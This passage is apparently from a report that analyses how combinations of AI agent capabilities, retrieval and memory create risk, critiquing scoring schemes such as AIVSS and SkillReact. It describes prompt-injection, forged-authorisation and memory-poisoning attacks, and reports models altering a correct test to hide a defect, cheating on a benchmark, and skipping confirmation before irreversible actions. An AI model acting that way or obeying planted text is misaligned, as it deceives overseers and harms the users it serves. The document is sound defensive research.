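A graph of pairs cannot represent this rule because each arrow means that one capability is enough to provide another. If no arrow leads to $f$, the graph shows $f$ as unreachable even for a system with both $u_1$ and $u_2$. Adding an arrow from $u_1$ to $f$ would wrongly show reading customer files as unsafe by itself. Spera concedes that a designer can add an artificial point for "$u_1$ and $u_2$ together", but the designer must already know that the combination matters.

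"Pairwise" here describes the arrows, not the tests. A tester who tried every pair of grants would find this harm but would miss the trifecta if each of its three capabilities came from a different grant.

Spera does not present the example as new mathematics, and notes that security researchers have long studied how privileges combine. In practice, the example means that approving each component separately does not guarantee a safe system. The same is true of separate agents that share their work. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes two agents that each stay within their permissions but together break a rule. A monitor can detect the violation only by following both agents.

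Two of Spera's other results look wrong. One is that capabilities have diminishing returns, meaning that each adds no more to the closure of a larger set than to that of a smaller one. In the example above, $u_1$ and $u_2$ would each add only themselves to an empty system. But once $u_1$ is present, adding $u_2$ adds both $u_2$ and $f$, so returns increase at the step where the harm appears.

The other result concerns minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe sets that become safe if any one member is removed. Checking whether a given set is one of these requires only its closure and the closure of each version with one member missing, all of which Spera's own algorithm computes quickly. Yet Spera classes this check as coNP-complete, which would make it impractical for large systems in the worst case. Listing every minimal unsafe set can be hard, since their number can grow exponentially, but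 the office assistant's five grants give only 32 sets to check.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that dangerous combinations can exist but not how common they are. Spera analysed 900 task records from two public collections and found that 42.6% contained a step with several prerequisites that all had to be met. These were ordinary task dependencies, such as a flight booking that needs both a price and a visa check, so the figure does not mean that 42.6% of agents have a dangerous combination. A count of dangerous pairs in a real tool registry would be more useful to a deployer.

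The theorem also doesn't indicate whether a model will use the capabilities it has. In the hypergraph, a rule takes effect whenever its conditions hold. A real model may ignore the hostile email, and Spera leaves rules that work only some of the time to future research. Actual behavior can differ greatly from what the hypergraph assumes. Willison reports that in a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in 2026, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the automatic reviewer on.

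If the attempts were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. But they came from only 72 scenarios, and attackers adapt. According to Willison, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 published defences in an earlier paper, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. He would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result.

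### Minimal cut sets

Safety engineers can find such combinations with a fault tree, which traces an accident, called the top event, back to its causes. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* describes the two main connections between events as OR gates, which pass a failure on if any input occurs, and AND gates, which do so only if all inputs occur. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is just enough to cause the top event. If it contains only one event, that event is a single point of failure. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) calls the US nuclear regulator's 1981 handbook the leading reference on the method.

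Spera's minimal unsafe sets are minimal cut sets in which the basic events are capabilities. For the office assistant, three of them are:

| Harm | Minimal set of capabilities |
|---|---|
| Data theft by injection | Untrusted content, private data, outward channel |
| Payment by injection | Untrusted content, payment access |
| Deletion by mistake | Permission to delete |

To prevent all three harms, the firm must remove at least one capability from each row. Removing access to untrusted content prevents the first two, but preventing the third requires removing a different capability.

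The size of each set depends on how the firm divides capabilities. The GitHub connector that Willison describes can read public reports written by strangers, read private code and publish changes, so this one tool provides all three parts of the trifecta. If the firm counts each tool as one capability, the minimal set for data theft has one member.

A full fault tree would also include events that the firm does not control, such as a hostile email arriving and the model obeying it. Unlike permissions, which are either on or off, these events have probabilities. The list of minimal sets shows which harms are possible, and the probabilities determine how often those harms happen.

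### Zero, then a jump

For a single conjunctive harm with minimal set $M$, the risk of a system that holds the grants $S$ is

$$R(S) = \begin{cases} q & \text{if } M \subseteq S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $q$ is the chance of harm once the set is complete. The trifecta has eight possible configurations. The risk is zero in seven of them and $q$ in the eighth. Adding the separate risks of the three capabilities gives zero, and so does multiplying them. The multiplicative rule for risk ratios is undefined, as always with a zero baseline. The function can be written as $q$ times three on-off switches, but that is a product of permissions, not of separately measured risks.

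When a harm requires several capabilities, the last one granted appears to cause all of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that once the firm has granted every capability a harm requires, the expected monthly loss from that harm is 300 euros for data theft, 100 euros for payment by injection and 10 euros for deletion by mistake. If these are the only harms and further grants don't change their likelihood, the total expected loss is the sum for the harms that have become possible. The table shows how this total grows when the firm adds the same five capabilities in two different orders.

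| Order of adding | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, private data, outward channel, payment, untrusted content | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 410 |
| Untrusted content, private data, outward channel, payment, deletion | 0 | 0 | 300 | 400 | 410 |

Untrusted content seems to add 400 euros of risk in the first order and nothing in the second. Testing each capability alone would find only the 10 euros from deletion. Removing each capability separately from the full system gives savings that add up to 1,110 euros, far more than the total risk of 410 euros, because the sum counts data theft three times and payment by injection twice.

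Real systems will not follow the step function exactly, because $q$ also depends on exposure and on the model. The function's predictions of zero are easier to test. If a tester sees data theft in a configuration that is supposed to have no outward channel, the list of capabilities is wrong. Anyone who thought Claude's restricted browsing could not send data out would have made this mistake.

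## Estimating risk from the permission list alone

A firm can read through an assistant's permissions in an afternoon, before it switches anything on, whereas measuring the interaction between two grants took about 1,600 runs in the earlier example. Several groups have tried to calculate a risk score from such a list, either by adding up a weight for each permission or by searching for combinations they consider dangerous.

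### Adding up weights

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose a weighted attack surface, which counts the tools an agent can see and gives riskier tools more weight. For a set $V$ of visible tools,

$$WAS(V) = \sum_{t \in V} \text{risk}(t), \qquad \text{risk}(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{low} \\ 1 & \text{medium} \\ 4 & \text{high} \end{cases}$$

Tools that only read or search are low-risk. Tools that make reversible changes, such as moving a file, are medium-risk. Tools that send email, delete, share or pay are high-risk because their actions are irreversible, are visible to outsiders or move money.

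Suppose the office assistant can search the web, read the inbox, draft replies, send mail and make payments. Its score is 0 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. If the firm removes web search and inbox access, the score is still 9, even though an outsider would then struggle to steal data or trigger a payment. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that a tool can be harmless by itself but dangerous in combination with others, and they leave that problem to future work.

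The weights are a judgement. Two annotators sorted the tools into tiers and settled disagreements by choosing the higher tier. Iyer and Babu picked a weight of 4 for high-risk tools as the smallest whole number that makes one high-risk step outweigh two medium ones, although 3 would already do that. They report that 3 or 5 gives the same results when their system uses the weights to decide which tools to show, given a suitable adjustment elsewhere. The score does change, however. Their full registry scores 95 and has 26 tools above the lowest tier, which implies 23 high-risk tools and 3 medium ones. It would score 72 with a weight of 3 and 118 with a weight of 5. Rankings can also change. An agent with one high-risk tool ranks below an agent with four medium-risk tools if the weight is 3, and above it if the weight is 5.

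Their experiment also gives a rough check on the score, because it measured how often planted instructions worked under different ways of choosing which tools to show the agent. The agent was a simple program that obeyed any planted instruction if it could see the tool the instruction required, so the differences in success rate came entirely from which tools were visible.

| Tools shown at each step | Average weighted surface | Attack success rate |
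|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 95 | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request's wording | 7.77 | 100% |
| All that could run at that point | 4.74 | 75% |
| Only those needed next for the task | 0.45 | 25% |
| The same, but risky tools stay hidden until authorised | 0.34 | 0% |

The score puts the five methods in roughly the right order but poorly reflects the size of the differences between them. Cutting the score from 95 to 7.77 stopped no attacks, while cutting it from 0.45 to 0.34 stopped all that remained. An attack needs one particular tool to be visible at one moment, and an average over tools and steps can easily obscure that.

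The last two methods gave the same 25% and 0% with seven real language models. The 25% arises because Iyer and Babu put a risky shortcut in 20 of the 80 tasks. When they allowed the planted text to include a forged authorisation, attacks on the last method also succeeded 25% of the time. The firm could not tell from a list of tools whether an attacker can forge an authorisation.

### OWASP's severity score

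OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, has a more elaborate score called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 in March. The score starts from a particular flaw, which an assessor rates from 0 to 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software vulnerabilities. The assessor then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors and adds them up. The factors include the agent's autonomy, the breadth of its tools and whether it keeps memories across sessions, but also how opaque its decisions are and how far natural language controls it. With $C$ for the CVSS score and $F$ for the sum of the factors,

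$$AIVSS = \left[\,C + (10 - C) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T\,\right] \times M$$

where $T$ runs from 0.5 for a purely theoretical attack to 1 for one in active use, and $M$ from 1 for weak safeguards down to 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session and later acts on them. The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.7 and the factors add up to 8. With the default $T$ of 0.97 and no safeguards, the result is

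$$8.7 + 1.3 \times 0.8 \times 0.97 \approx 9.7$$

OWASP gives this agent the full point for memory and calls the retained credentials the "core vulnerability". If the agent forgot everything between sessions, this attack would be impossible. But setting the memory factor to zero lowers $F$ only to 7 and the score only to 9.6. An assessor would presumably withdraw the finding, but would have to understand the attack to do so, because no factor in the formula can be a necessary condition.

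OWASP describes an agent's capabilities as "force multipliers" for technical flaws, and its guidance tells assessors to consider how components interact. The formula does neither. For a given flaw, each factor adds the same amount whatever the other factors are. The flaw and the factors combine by the rule for independent causes from earlier, since with $M = 1$ the formula can be rewritten as

$$\frac{AIVSS}{10} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{C}{10}\right)\left(1 - \frac{TF}{10}\right)$$

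The agent's capabilities can add fewer points when the flaw is more severe. Some flattening is unavoidable on a scale that stops at 10, but a true multiplier would add more points for more severe flaws.

The factors also correspond poorly to the permissions the firm grants. Email, payment and code execution all fall largely under "tools", which reaches its maximum once the agent has broad, high-authority tools of any kind. Granting payment access to an agent already at that maximum may not change the score. In one OWASP example, an attacker gradually steers an online assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The assistant has no external tools and scores zero on that factor, but the overall score rises from 2.1 ("low") on CVSS to 7.1 ("high") on AIVSS.

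All ten factors count equally, but there is little justification for this. In a December 2025 survey, OWASP's contributors ranked failures of access control first among ten categories of risk. They did not rank the factors, so the survey cannot show whether memory deserves the same weight as autonomy. OWASP describes the 0.67 for strong safeguards as a provisional value that the designers agreed on and that future data should correct.

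Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* gives an earlier version of the formula, which averaged the CVSS score with a separate agentic score before applying the threat multiplier. A low agentic score could therefore lower a severe flaw's rating, whereas in the new version an agent's capabilities can only raise it.

OWASP calls the scores ordinal, meaning they rank findings but don't measure how far apart the findings are. It advises against averaging the scores or acting on differences within a severity band. For the same reason, the firm should not treat the difference between 9.6 and 9.7 as memory's contribution to risk.

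### Where weights have come from before

Security researchers had the same difficulty with ordinary software. Manadhata and Wing's attack-surface metric, from about 2010, adds up a program's methods, communication channels and data items. It weights each one by the damage an attacker could do through it, divided by the effort needed to reach it. The analyst still has to assign numbers to different levels of privilege and access.

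Soon afterwards, researchers scoring Android apps took their weights from data. They fitted a probability model to the permissions that apps in the store requested, and rated an app as riskier when its set of permissions was less probable. This removes much of the guesswork, but it measures how unusual an app is rather than how much harm it could do. If nearly every office assistant could read mail from strangers and send mail, that combination would be rated as low risk.

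### Searching for forbidden combinations

Other Android researchers looked at which apps could do harm together. One project, MR-Droid, analysed 13 million pairs of apps. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, apply that approach to agent skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that users install to extend an agent. They point out that Android's operating system handles communication between apps by fixed rules, whereas a language model decides what to do with the skills it has.

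The SkillReact system searches each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities: reading files, writing files, sending data over the network, accepting network connections, reading environment variables (settings that often contain passwords), starting programs, using credentials and inspecting the system. It then checks for ten forbidden combinations. Reading files combined with sending data over the network, for example, counts as possible data exfiltration.

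Wang and colleagues tried to download all 5,128 skills they found listed on ClawHub, a public registry for OpenClaw, the agent Summer Yue used. They obtained 1,520. Of these, 869 each contained a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 form 211,575 possible pairs, and in 47,075 of them (22.25%), the two skills together had a forbidden combination that neither had alone. These are candidates, from a real registry, for the kind of pair that Spera proved can exist.

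SkillReact's check takes under a millisecond, and Wang and colleagues suggest running it whenever someone installs a skill, to block additions that complete a critical combination and warn about less serious ones. Its main weakness is that it flags too many pairs. The 22.25% figure excludes every pair containing one of the 869 skills that failed alone. If those are included, about 86% of the 1.15 million possible pairs among the 1,520 skills contain a forbidden combination, so a warning gives the user little useful information.

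The ten rules also overlap. Seven name two capabilities and three name three, but each of the longer rules contains one of the shorter ones. For example, the "lethal trifecta" rule requires credentials, file reading and outbound network access. It omits Willison's third element, untrusted content, and any pair of skills that matches it also matches the rules for data exfiltration and credential theft. Any set of skills that SkillReact flags must therefore contain a single skill or a pair that it would also flag, so it could not detect three skills that are safe in every pair but dangerous as a trio.

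### Why 22.25% and 18.2% have different units

To find out how many warnings were real, Wang and colleagues drew 20 examples for each rule, 200 in total. Two language models assessed each example, then a human auditor made the final decision, upholding 39. Some false alarms come from detectors that match words regardless of their meaning, so a phrase like "no API keys needed" can count as evidence that a skill uses credentials.

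The share of warnings upheld ranged from 1 in 20 to 9 in 20, depending on the rule. Only 2 in 20 were upheld for data exfiltration, the rule that accounts for the most warnings. Weighting each rule by how often it occurs gives an overall rate of 18.2%, with a 95% interval from 11.3% to 27.4%.

This is a percentage of hits, while the 22.25% is a percentage of pairs. A hit is one pair of skills matching one rule. A pair can match several rules, so the 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 hits. Multiplying the two percentages gives 4.05%, but this equals the proportion of dangerous pairs among all pairs only if the hits within each pair are either all valid or all invalid.

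The share of valid hits can rise while the share of dangerous pairs falls. Suppose one pair has three hits and another has one. If the auditor upholds one hit in each pair, half of the hits are valid but both pairs are dangerous. If the auditor upholds all three hits in the first pair and rejects the one in the second, three quarters of the hits are valid but only half of the pairs are dangerous.

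Without that assumption, the audit gives an upper bound on the number of dangerous pairs. Every dangerous pair has at least one valid hit, so there cannot be more dangerous pairs than valid hits. An estimated 14,356 hits are valid, so at most about 6.8% of all pairs are dangerous. At the top of the estimate's 95% interval, the bound would be about 10%.

The audit has other weaknesses, which Wang and colleagues mostly acknowledge. The only auditor saw both models' verdicts before deciding. The models agreed on 159 of the 200 examples, and the auditor never overruled them on these. The models may have been right, or the auditor may have deferred to them. A pair counted as "valid" if both capabilities were real and the harm was plausible, which is much weaker evidence of danger than a successful attack. The sample also contained only flagged pairs, so it can't be used to estimate how many dangerous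 pairs SkillReact missed.

### Which permission accounts for the warnings

Wang and colleagues switched off one detector at a time and recalculated the share of flagged pairs, which was originally 0.2225. The share fell by 0.206, or about 92%, without the detector for outbound network access, and by 0.098, or 44%, without the one for file reading.

These two drops alone add up to more than 100% because both include any pair flagged for reading files and sending data, which disappears when either detector is off. The same double counting occurs in the office assistant's expected losses. So it is wrong to conclude that outbound access causes 92% of the risk and file reading 44%, or to rescale the two figures to add up to 100%.

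Removing the rules one at a time produces the opposite error. The ten drops add up to only about 0.114, roughly half the original rate, because a pair that matches several rules stays flagged when one is removed. Removing the "lethal trifecta" rule doesn't change the rate at all, even though 6,996 pairs match it.

Switching off a detector also lets more skills pass the individual check and enter the pool, so the new flagged rate applies to a different set of pairs. That is why the rate rose by 0.005 when Wang and colleagues switched off the detector for environment variables. The effect of outbound access is clearer in the original pool, where at most 2,254 of the 47,075 flagged pairs match a rule that does not involve it. At least 95% of the flagged pairs would therefore no longer be flagged if neither skill could send data out.

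File reading's second place is much less certain. To check the detectors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently labelled 50 of the skills. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two sets of labels scored 0.50 for outbound access but only 0.03 for file reading, whose detector accounts for nearly half of the flagged rate.

### What models do with a dangerous pair

Wang and colleagues then tested whether models would act on the combinations. They focused on the "dropper", in which an agent downloads a program and runs it. They used 13 flagged pairs, all of which included a popular skill for Apple Notes, and directly asked the model to carry out the download. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the commands in all 39 trials, although in three it only downloaded the file.

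A smaller test gave several models the same request with the same three pairs, three times each. Haiku 4.5 downloaded and ran the file in all nine trials. Opus 4.7 downloaded it without running it in eight and refused once, and Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. A version without tools counted only whether the model's written answer complied, and six models from other companies complied in anywhere from one to all nine of their trials. The permission list was identical throughout, so nobody could have predicted any of these differences from it.

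Model disposition, meaning how readily a model takes a harmful action that its tools allow, does not seem to be fixed either. In an earlier round, the models saw abstract descriptions of capabilities instead of real skill files, and the tests covered three kinds of harm. Sonnet 4.6 made a harmful tool call in 10 of 27 trials and Haiku 4.5 in 4, whereas Haiku 4.5 had the higher rate in later testing. None of the earlier round's 27 trials with planted instructions led to a harmful call.

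These results don't show whether the pair of skills contributed anything. To find out, Wang and colleagues kept the harmful request fixed and changed only the skills in the prompt. They tested the six models from other companies, with three runs each.

| Skills in the prompt | Runs that complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| The Apple Notes skill alone | 12 of 18 |
| Its partner alone | 11 of 18 |
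| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The dangerous pair | 11 of 18 |

The models were no more compliant with the dangerous pair of skills than with an unrelated pair, and they were most compliant with no skills at all. Wang and colleagues conclude that the installed skills determine what an agent can reach, while the model and the request determine what it does. Having skills also appeared to reduce compliance, but this is less certain because, with three runs per model, a gap of six runs could come from two models changing their behaviour.

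The control also tests less than it may seem to, because it had no tools and a model could "comply" in writing regardless of its skills. In the trials with Claude, the harness always provided a command shell, which can download and run a file without any skill, so the skills never determined what the models could access. The comparison therefore tests whether the text of a dangerous pair of skills makes a model more willing to comply, not whether granting the permissions makes harm more likely. Testing that would require removing the shell in some runs, since even a willing model can't run anything without a way to execute commands. A firm that reviewed only the list of skills would not know the shell was there.

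## Experiments that add retrieval or memory

Experiments can measure how much more often the same model does harm, on the same request, once it can read documents or keep notes, which a permission list cannot show. Retrieval and memory suit such experiments because researchers can change only the text the model reads. That text may be benign, such as an ordinary web page or a record of the user's habits, or an attacker may have planted it. Most experiments so far use benign text, and they often still find harm.

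### Reading a page and fetching it

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, gave models harmful requests, such as writing a bomb threat, along with a real web page on the subject. The 320 requests came from HarmBench, a standard test set. Some of the 1,405 pages argued against the harmful act, while others, at the opposite end of the range, supplied what the request asked for. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The experiment therefore measures misuse, in which a user asks for a dangerous answer and gets it. No attacker tampered with the pages.

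Four conditions separated the effect of the text from the effect of calling a tool to get it. The last three used the same saved copy of each page.

| Condition | What the model receives | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The request alone | 1.80 |
| Inline | The page's text, pasted in with the request | 2.47 |
| Deferred | An instruction to fetch the page, then the request in a second turn | 2.44 |
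| Agent | The request and the page's address together, so that the model fetches and then answers | 2.66 |

Pasting in the text raises the mean by 0.67 points, and having the model fetch the same text adds another 0.19, so most of the increase comes from the text. The 0.19 is less certain because the difference was statistically significant for only five of the eight models, and because the agent's system prompt, unlike the inline prompt, told it to call the tool first and then answer from the result.

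The deferred condition is a better test of the tool call because it uses the same tool and instructions as the agent condition. The only difference is that the model fetches the page before it sees the harmful request. This lowers harmfulness by 0.22 points compared with the agent condition. Nawal and colleagues attribute the difference to "commitment bias", meaning that a model is less likely to refuse a request once it has begun to act on it. A second turn might also help by giving the model another chance to refuse. To check this, they put a harmless greeting before the ordinary agent prompt. In six models, the greeting lowered harmfulness by 0.10 points, compared with 0.29 for deferring the request, so the extra turn could explain about a third of the benefit.

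Even pages that opposed the harmful act raised the mean to 2.25. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat, then wrote one after reading a fire-safety page about evacuating buildings, which contained nothing about how to write threats. In a sample of such answers from two Qwen models, about 90% of the three-word sequences did not appear in the page, which suggests that the content came mostly from the models' training.

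The page's topic matters a great deal. When Nawal and colleagues substituted pages unrelated to the request, the agent's mean harmfulness score fell to 1.72, slightly below the control, even though those pages covered cash-machine malware, the drug MDMA and a Linux security flaw. Neither a tool call nor a long insertion of text was enough to raise harmfulness on average unless the page matched the request.

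Nawal and colleagues summarise their results for on-topic pages as a sum:

$$\Delta H = \alpha + \beta B + \gamma s$$

Here $\Delta H$ is the rise above the control, and $\alpha$ is the part due to having any relevant page. $B$ is 1 if the model fetches the page in response to the harmful request and 0 otherwise, and $s$ runs from 0 for a page that opposes the act to 1 for one that enables it. From the reported averages, $\beta$ is 0.22 and $\gamma$ is about 0.66. The formula is additive but assumes a fixed topic. With off-topic pages $\beta$ falls to 0.12, so the effect of the tool call seems to depend on the page's topic, and a formula covering both cases would need an interaction term.

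The eight models were small and open, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and came from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3, Granite 3.1, Llama 3.1 and Phi-4 families. On six larger closed models, pages opposing the act raised harmfulness by 0.07 to 0.61 points. The increase was less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those averages leave out requests for copyrighted text, a quarter of the test set. On these requests, the same pages lowered harmfulness by 1.75 to 3.38 points in four of the six models, so including them would probably make the overall effect negative for some models. The tests included no model from 2026.

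### Documents with and without the answer

An experiment that gives the model a chosen page leaves out the search that would normally find it. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) included that search, a setup called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia. With the paragraphs, the share of unsafe answers rose markedly in eight of the models. For Llama-3-8B, it rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

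Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained an unsafe paragraph. With safe sets, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time. GPT-4o did so 11.4% of the time, up from 3.6% without documents, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed, from 0.3% to 0.7%. Rates were much higher with unsafe sets, such as 31.5% for Llama-3-8B. But An and colleagues did not assign safe and unsafe documents to questions at random. The unsafe ones appeared mostly for questions about malware, so the questions may account for part of the gap. All eleven models date from 2024 or earlier.

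Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, controlled which documents each model received. They used 346 harmful questions whose answers are all in Wikipedia. Each model answered with no documents, with a set that included the answer, with on-topic documents that lacked it, and with random documents on safe subjects. All five models were most harmful when they had the answer. They were least harmful with random documents, partly because they said that the documents didn't cover the question. Extra length alone therefore does not explain An and colleagues' result.

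On-topic documents without the answer clearly raised harmfulness only in Qwen-2.5-7B. The choice of models may explain much of the apparent conflict with the earlier studies. Three of the five models also appear in the experiment by Nawal and colleagues, where opposing pages raised harmfulness by 0.93 points in the same Qwen model and by 0.17 in Llama-3.1-8B, which is within the margin of error, and changed it by −0.05 in Gemma-3-12B. Of these three models, Qwen was the vulnerable one in both experiments. Neither experiment supports the general conclusion that retrieval makes models less safe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested only open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, leaving out commercial models because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of use.

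### A planted document

The condition that supplies the answer also approximates a knowledge base that an attacker has poisoned by adding a document. When supplied with the answer, the five models gave the correct harmful answer to between 41% and 91% of questions, compared with 6% to 26% without documents.

These figures apply only after the search has found the document. Ministral-3-8B answered 90.7% of questions correctly with the answer supplied and 18.8% with merely on-topic documents, a difference of about 72 percentage points. If the search returned a planted document for one relevant question in twenty (an invented rate), the document would raise the model's overall rate by 0.05 × (90.7 − 18.8), or about 3.6 points. A competent attacker would write the document so that the search finds it more often.

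The test documents were genuine Wikipedia articles with true answers, whereas an attacker might plant false bank details or instructions for the model. A model might readily repeat a dangerous fact but rarely follow a stranger's instructions, or the reverse. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how the office assistant would respond to a false invoice on the shared drive.

### A memory that keeps growing

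Unlike most retrieved documents, an assistant's memory comes from its own work. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with no attacker, in which an assistant at a medical practice stores notes about one diabetic patient and, months later, includes them in a reply to another.

Counting such failures over time does not show that memory causes them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran agents through a real Enron mailbox from the period before the company collapsed. Violations accumulated for agents with memory and for one without, as the emails became more numerous and more sensitive.

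They therefore replayed the first 200 messages into an agent's memory, froze the memory so that nothing new could be stored, and gave the agent 40 test requests. Then they reset the agent and did the same with 400 messages, 600, and so on. They also gave each request to the same model with no memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content could be traced to something stored. The messages came from Enron mailboxes and from two invented offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, with about 4,000 messages each.

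Violations generally rose as the history grew, but the increase varied widely among the eight memory designs. In the invented offices, designs that search the whole history by meaning reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while one that favours recent messages mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Designs that often retrieve summaries also tended to do worse, because a summary can merge facts about different people. In one example, a summary combined two employees' severance payments into a range, and the agent then promised a third employee a figure from the middle of it. Rates were lower on the Enron mail, but the designs ranked similarly.

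Shuffling the history in blocks of 50 messages left most of the upward trend intact. Shuffling individual messages changed the size of the effect for some designs, and greatly reduced it for MemTree, which stores memories in a tree, but the trend remained. Al-Tawaha and colleagues conclude that the memory's contents matter more than the order in which they arrived.

The percentages themselves should be heavily discounted. The main test set consists of requests that had already caused a violation with at least one design in a pilot, though a random set showed the same trend at lower rates. With 40 requests, a measured rate of 40% has a 95% interval of about 25% to 55%. When people checked the automated judge's findings, they confirmed only 81 of the 161 violations it had attributed to memory.

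Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's mistakes raise every point on the curve equally and so can't create a trend, but their audit gives some reason to doubt this. The judge wrongly flagged about 17% of safe answers written with memory, but only 5% of those written without it. If memory makes false alarms more common, a larger memory might increase them further.

### Why one number is not enough

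The risk that memory adds varies with how much history it holds and with the other capabilities the model has been granted. Memory is empty on the day the firm switches it on, so it has nothing to leak, and a test that day would find almost no added risk even if the memory were badly designed.

If the office assistant handles 1,000 tasks a month and each month of stored history adds 0.1 percentage points to its harm rate (again an invented figure), memory causes one harm in the first month, 12 in the twelfth and 78 over the year. Multiplying the first month's result by twelve would predict only 12 for the year. A retention period would limit memory's scope, much as a cumulative cap limits payments. If the harness deleted notes after three months, the added harm would level off at three a month and total 33 over the year.

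Most of the added risk can also appear after a single session of ordinary work. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had models repair outdated software tests for correct code and keep notes on the work. Later, the same models faced a correct test that was failing because a safeguard in the code was broken. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test to hide the defect 3% of the time. It did so 54% of the time with notes from one repair session, and 82% with notes from ten.

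### Preferences in the wrong place

A test that exposes a model to one kind of memory can miss the effects of another kind. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examines the settings a model chooses when it calls a tool. In one of its 105 scenarios, the stored notes record that a user likes to skim novels. The user then asks for a large update to a product catalogue, and the model sets the tool's validation to "quick" although the job needs "comprehensive".

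Dabas and colleagues tested eight models, ranging from Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, to GPT-5.4, from March 2026. Each model made the same call with no stored notes about habits, with neutral notes, and with notes that shared a theme such as impatience or thrift. The neutral notes matched the themed ones in length and format. The share of critical settings that moved from their no-memory value to a worse one was 5% to 12% with neutral notes and 38% to 83% with themed notes, depending on the model.

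These are deliberate worst cases, because an automated process rewrote each scenario up to four times to make GPT-5.2 go wrong as much as possible. When Dabas and colleagues moved the notes to scenarios they had not been written for, the excess over neutral notes fell by 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 59% for GPT-5.4. Part of the original effect came from words that the notes happened to share with the tool's settings.

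They also varied how many of the notes were about impatience. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of bad settings rose from 7% with no such notes to 88% when they made up a quarter of the total, then hardly changed as the share increased. GPT-5.4's rate rose gradually to 31%, although the main results give 48% for the same scenarios with only such notes. Adding up the effects of individual notes would badly overstate the total effect for Gemini, because the first few cause nearly all of the increase.

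Liang and colleagues let models write their own notes, which is closer to how an office assistant would acquire them. In 20 low-stakes coding jobs, such as deleting an old to-do file, a user told the model to stop asking for confirmation. The researchers then tested the model on 300 simulated high-stakes tasks, including payments. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check before taking an irreversible action less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet did so 66% to 81% of the time and Opus 35% to 58%. With the raw transcript instead, the rates were usually lower, between 10% and 60%.

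One of Sonnet's notes turned the user's remark about a single tidying job into a general rule, recording that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". A model that scored the notes rated 93% of them as broader than the user's instruction. The added risk therefore depends on how the harness stores past interactions as well as whether it stores them, but a permission list would not show how, because the entry would be "memory" either way.

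These experiments covered Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and GPT-5.6, which are newer than the models in the other experiments discussed here but older than the Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 models in the payment test described earlier. Newer models were not reliably safer. On a benchmark whose tests can be passed only by cheating, notes from honest repair work raised the cheating rate by 4 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and by 45 for Opus 4.8, from 29% to 74%. The rate for Fable 5, the strongest of the Claude models, rose from 18% to 19%.

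### Planted memories

An attacker can try to write the agent's notes instead. In an example from *MemSecBench* (2026), an agent reviews a document that contains an instruction and saves it in its notes as a supplier's preference. The benchmark checks whether planted content is still in memory, whether the agent later acts on it, and whether it can be removed without damaging legitimate notes. Every combination of harness and model tested was vulnerable to these attacks.

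Planted memories can have less effect as the history grows, unlike the benign build-up in the office tests. *MemPoison* (2026) reports tests of Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 with two memory systems. Increasing the stored records from 50 to 500 cut the rate of corrupted behaviour by 11 to 25 percentage points, but the rate was still 39% to 44%. Accuracy on legitimate tasks also fell, by 1 to 8 points, which suggests that both planted and useful records were getting lost among the rest. A growing memory could therefore put patients' privacy at more risk even as one old planted note becomes less dangerous. An attacker who can keep adding notes would presumably offset this protective effect.

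How the memory records its sources also seems to matter. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), one design stored what outsiders had told the agent as claims, each attributed to whoever made it, and resisted planted statements in all 42 trials. Designs that stored the same statements as plain facts failed against ordinary attacks, while raw transcripts, which keep the source, also resisted them. Zero failures in 42 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%, or about 19% if only the 14 distinct questions count as independent, and the attacks did not adapt to the defence. Still, the result fits with the benign experiments, in which the models' own notes usually did more harm than transcripts. Both the plain facts and the notes had lost the context the model needed to judge how far to rely on them.

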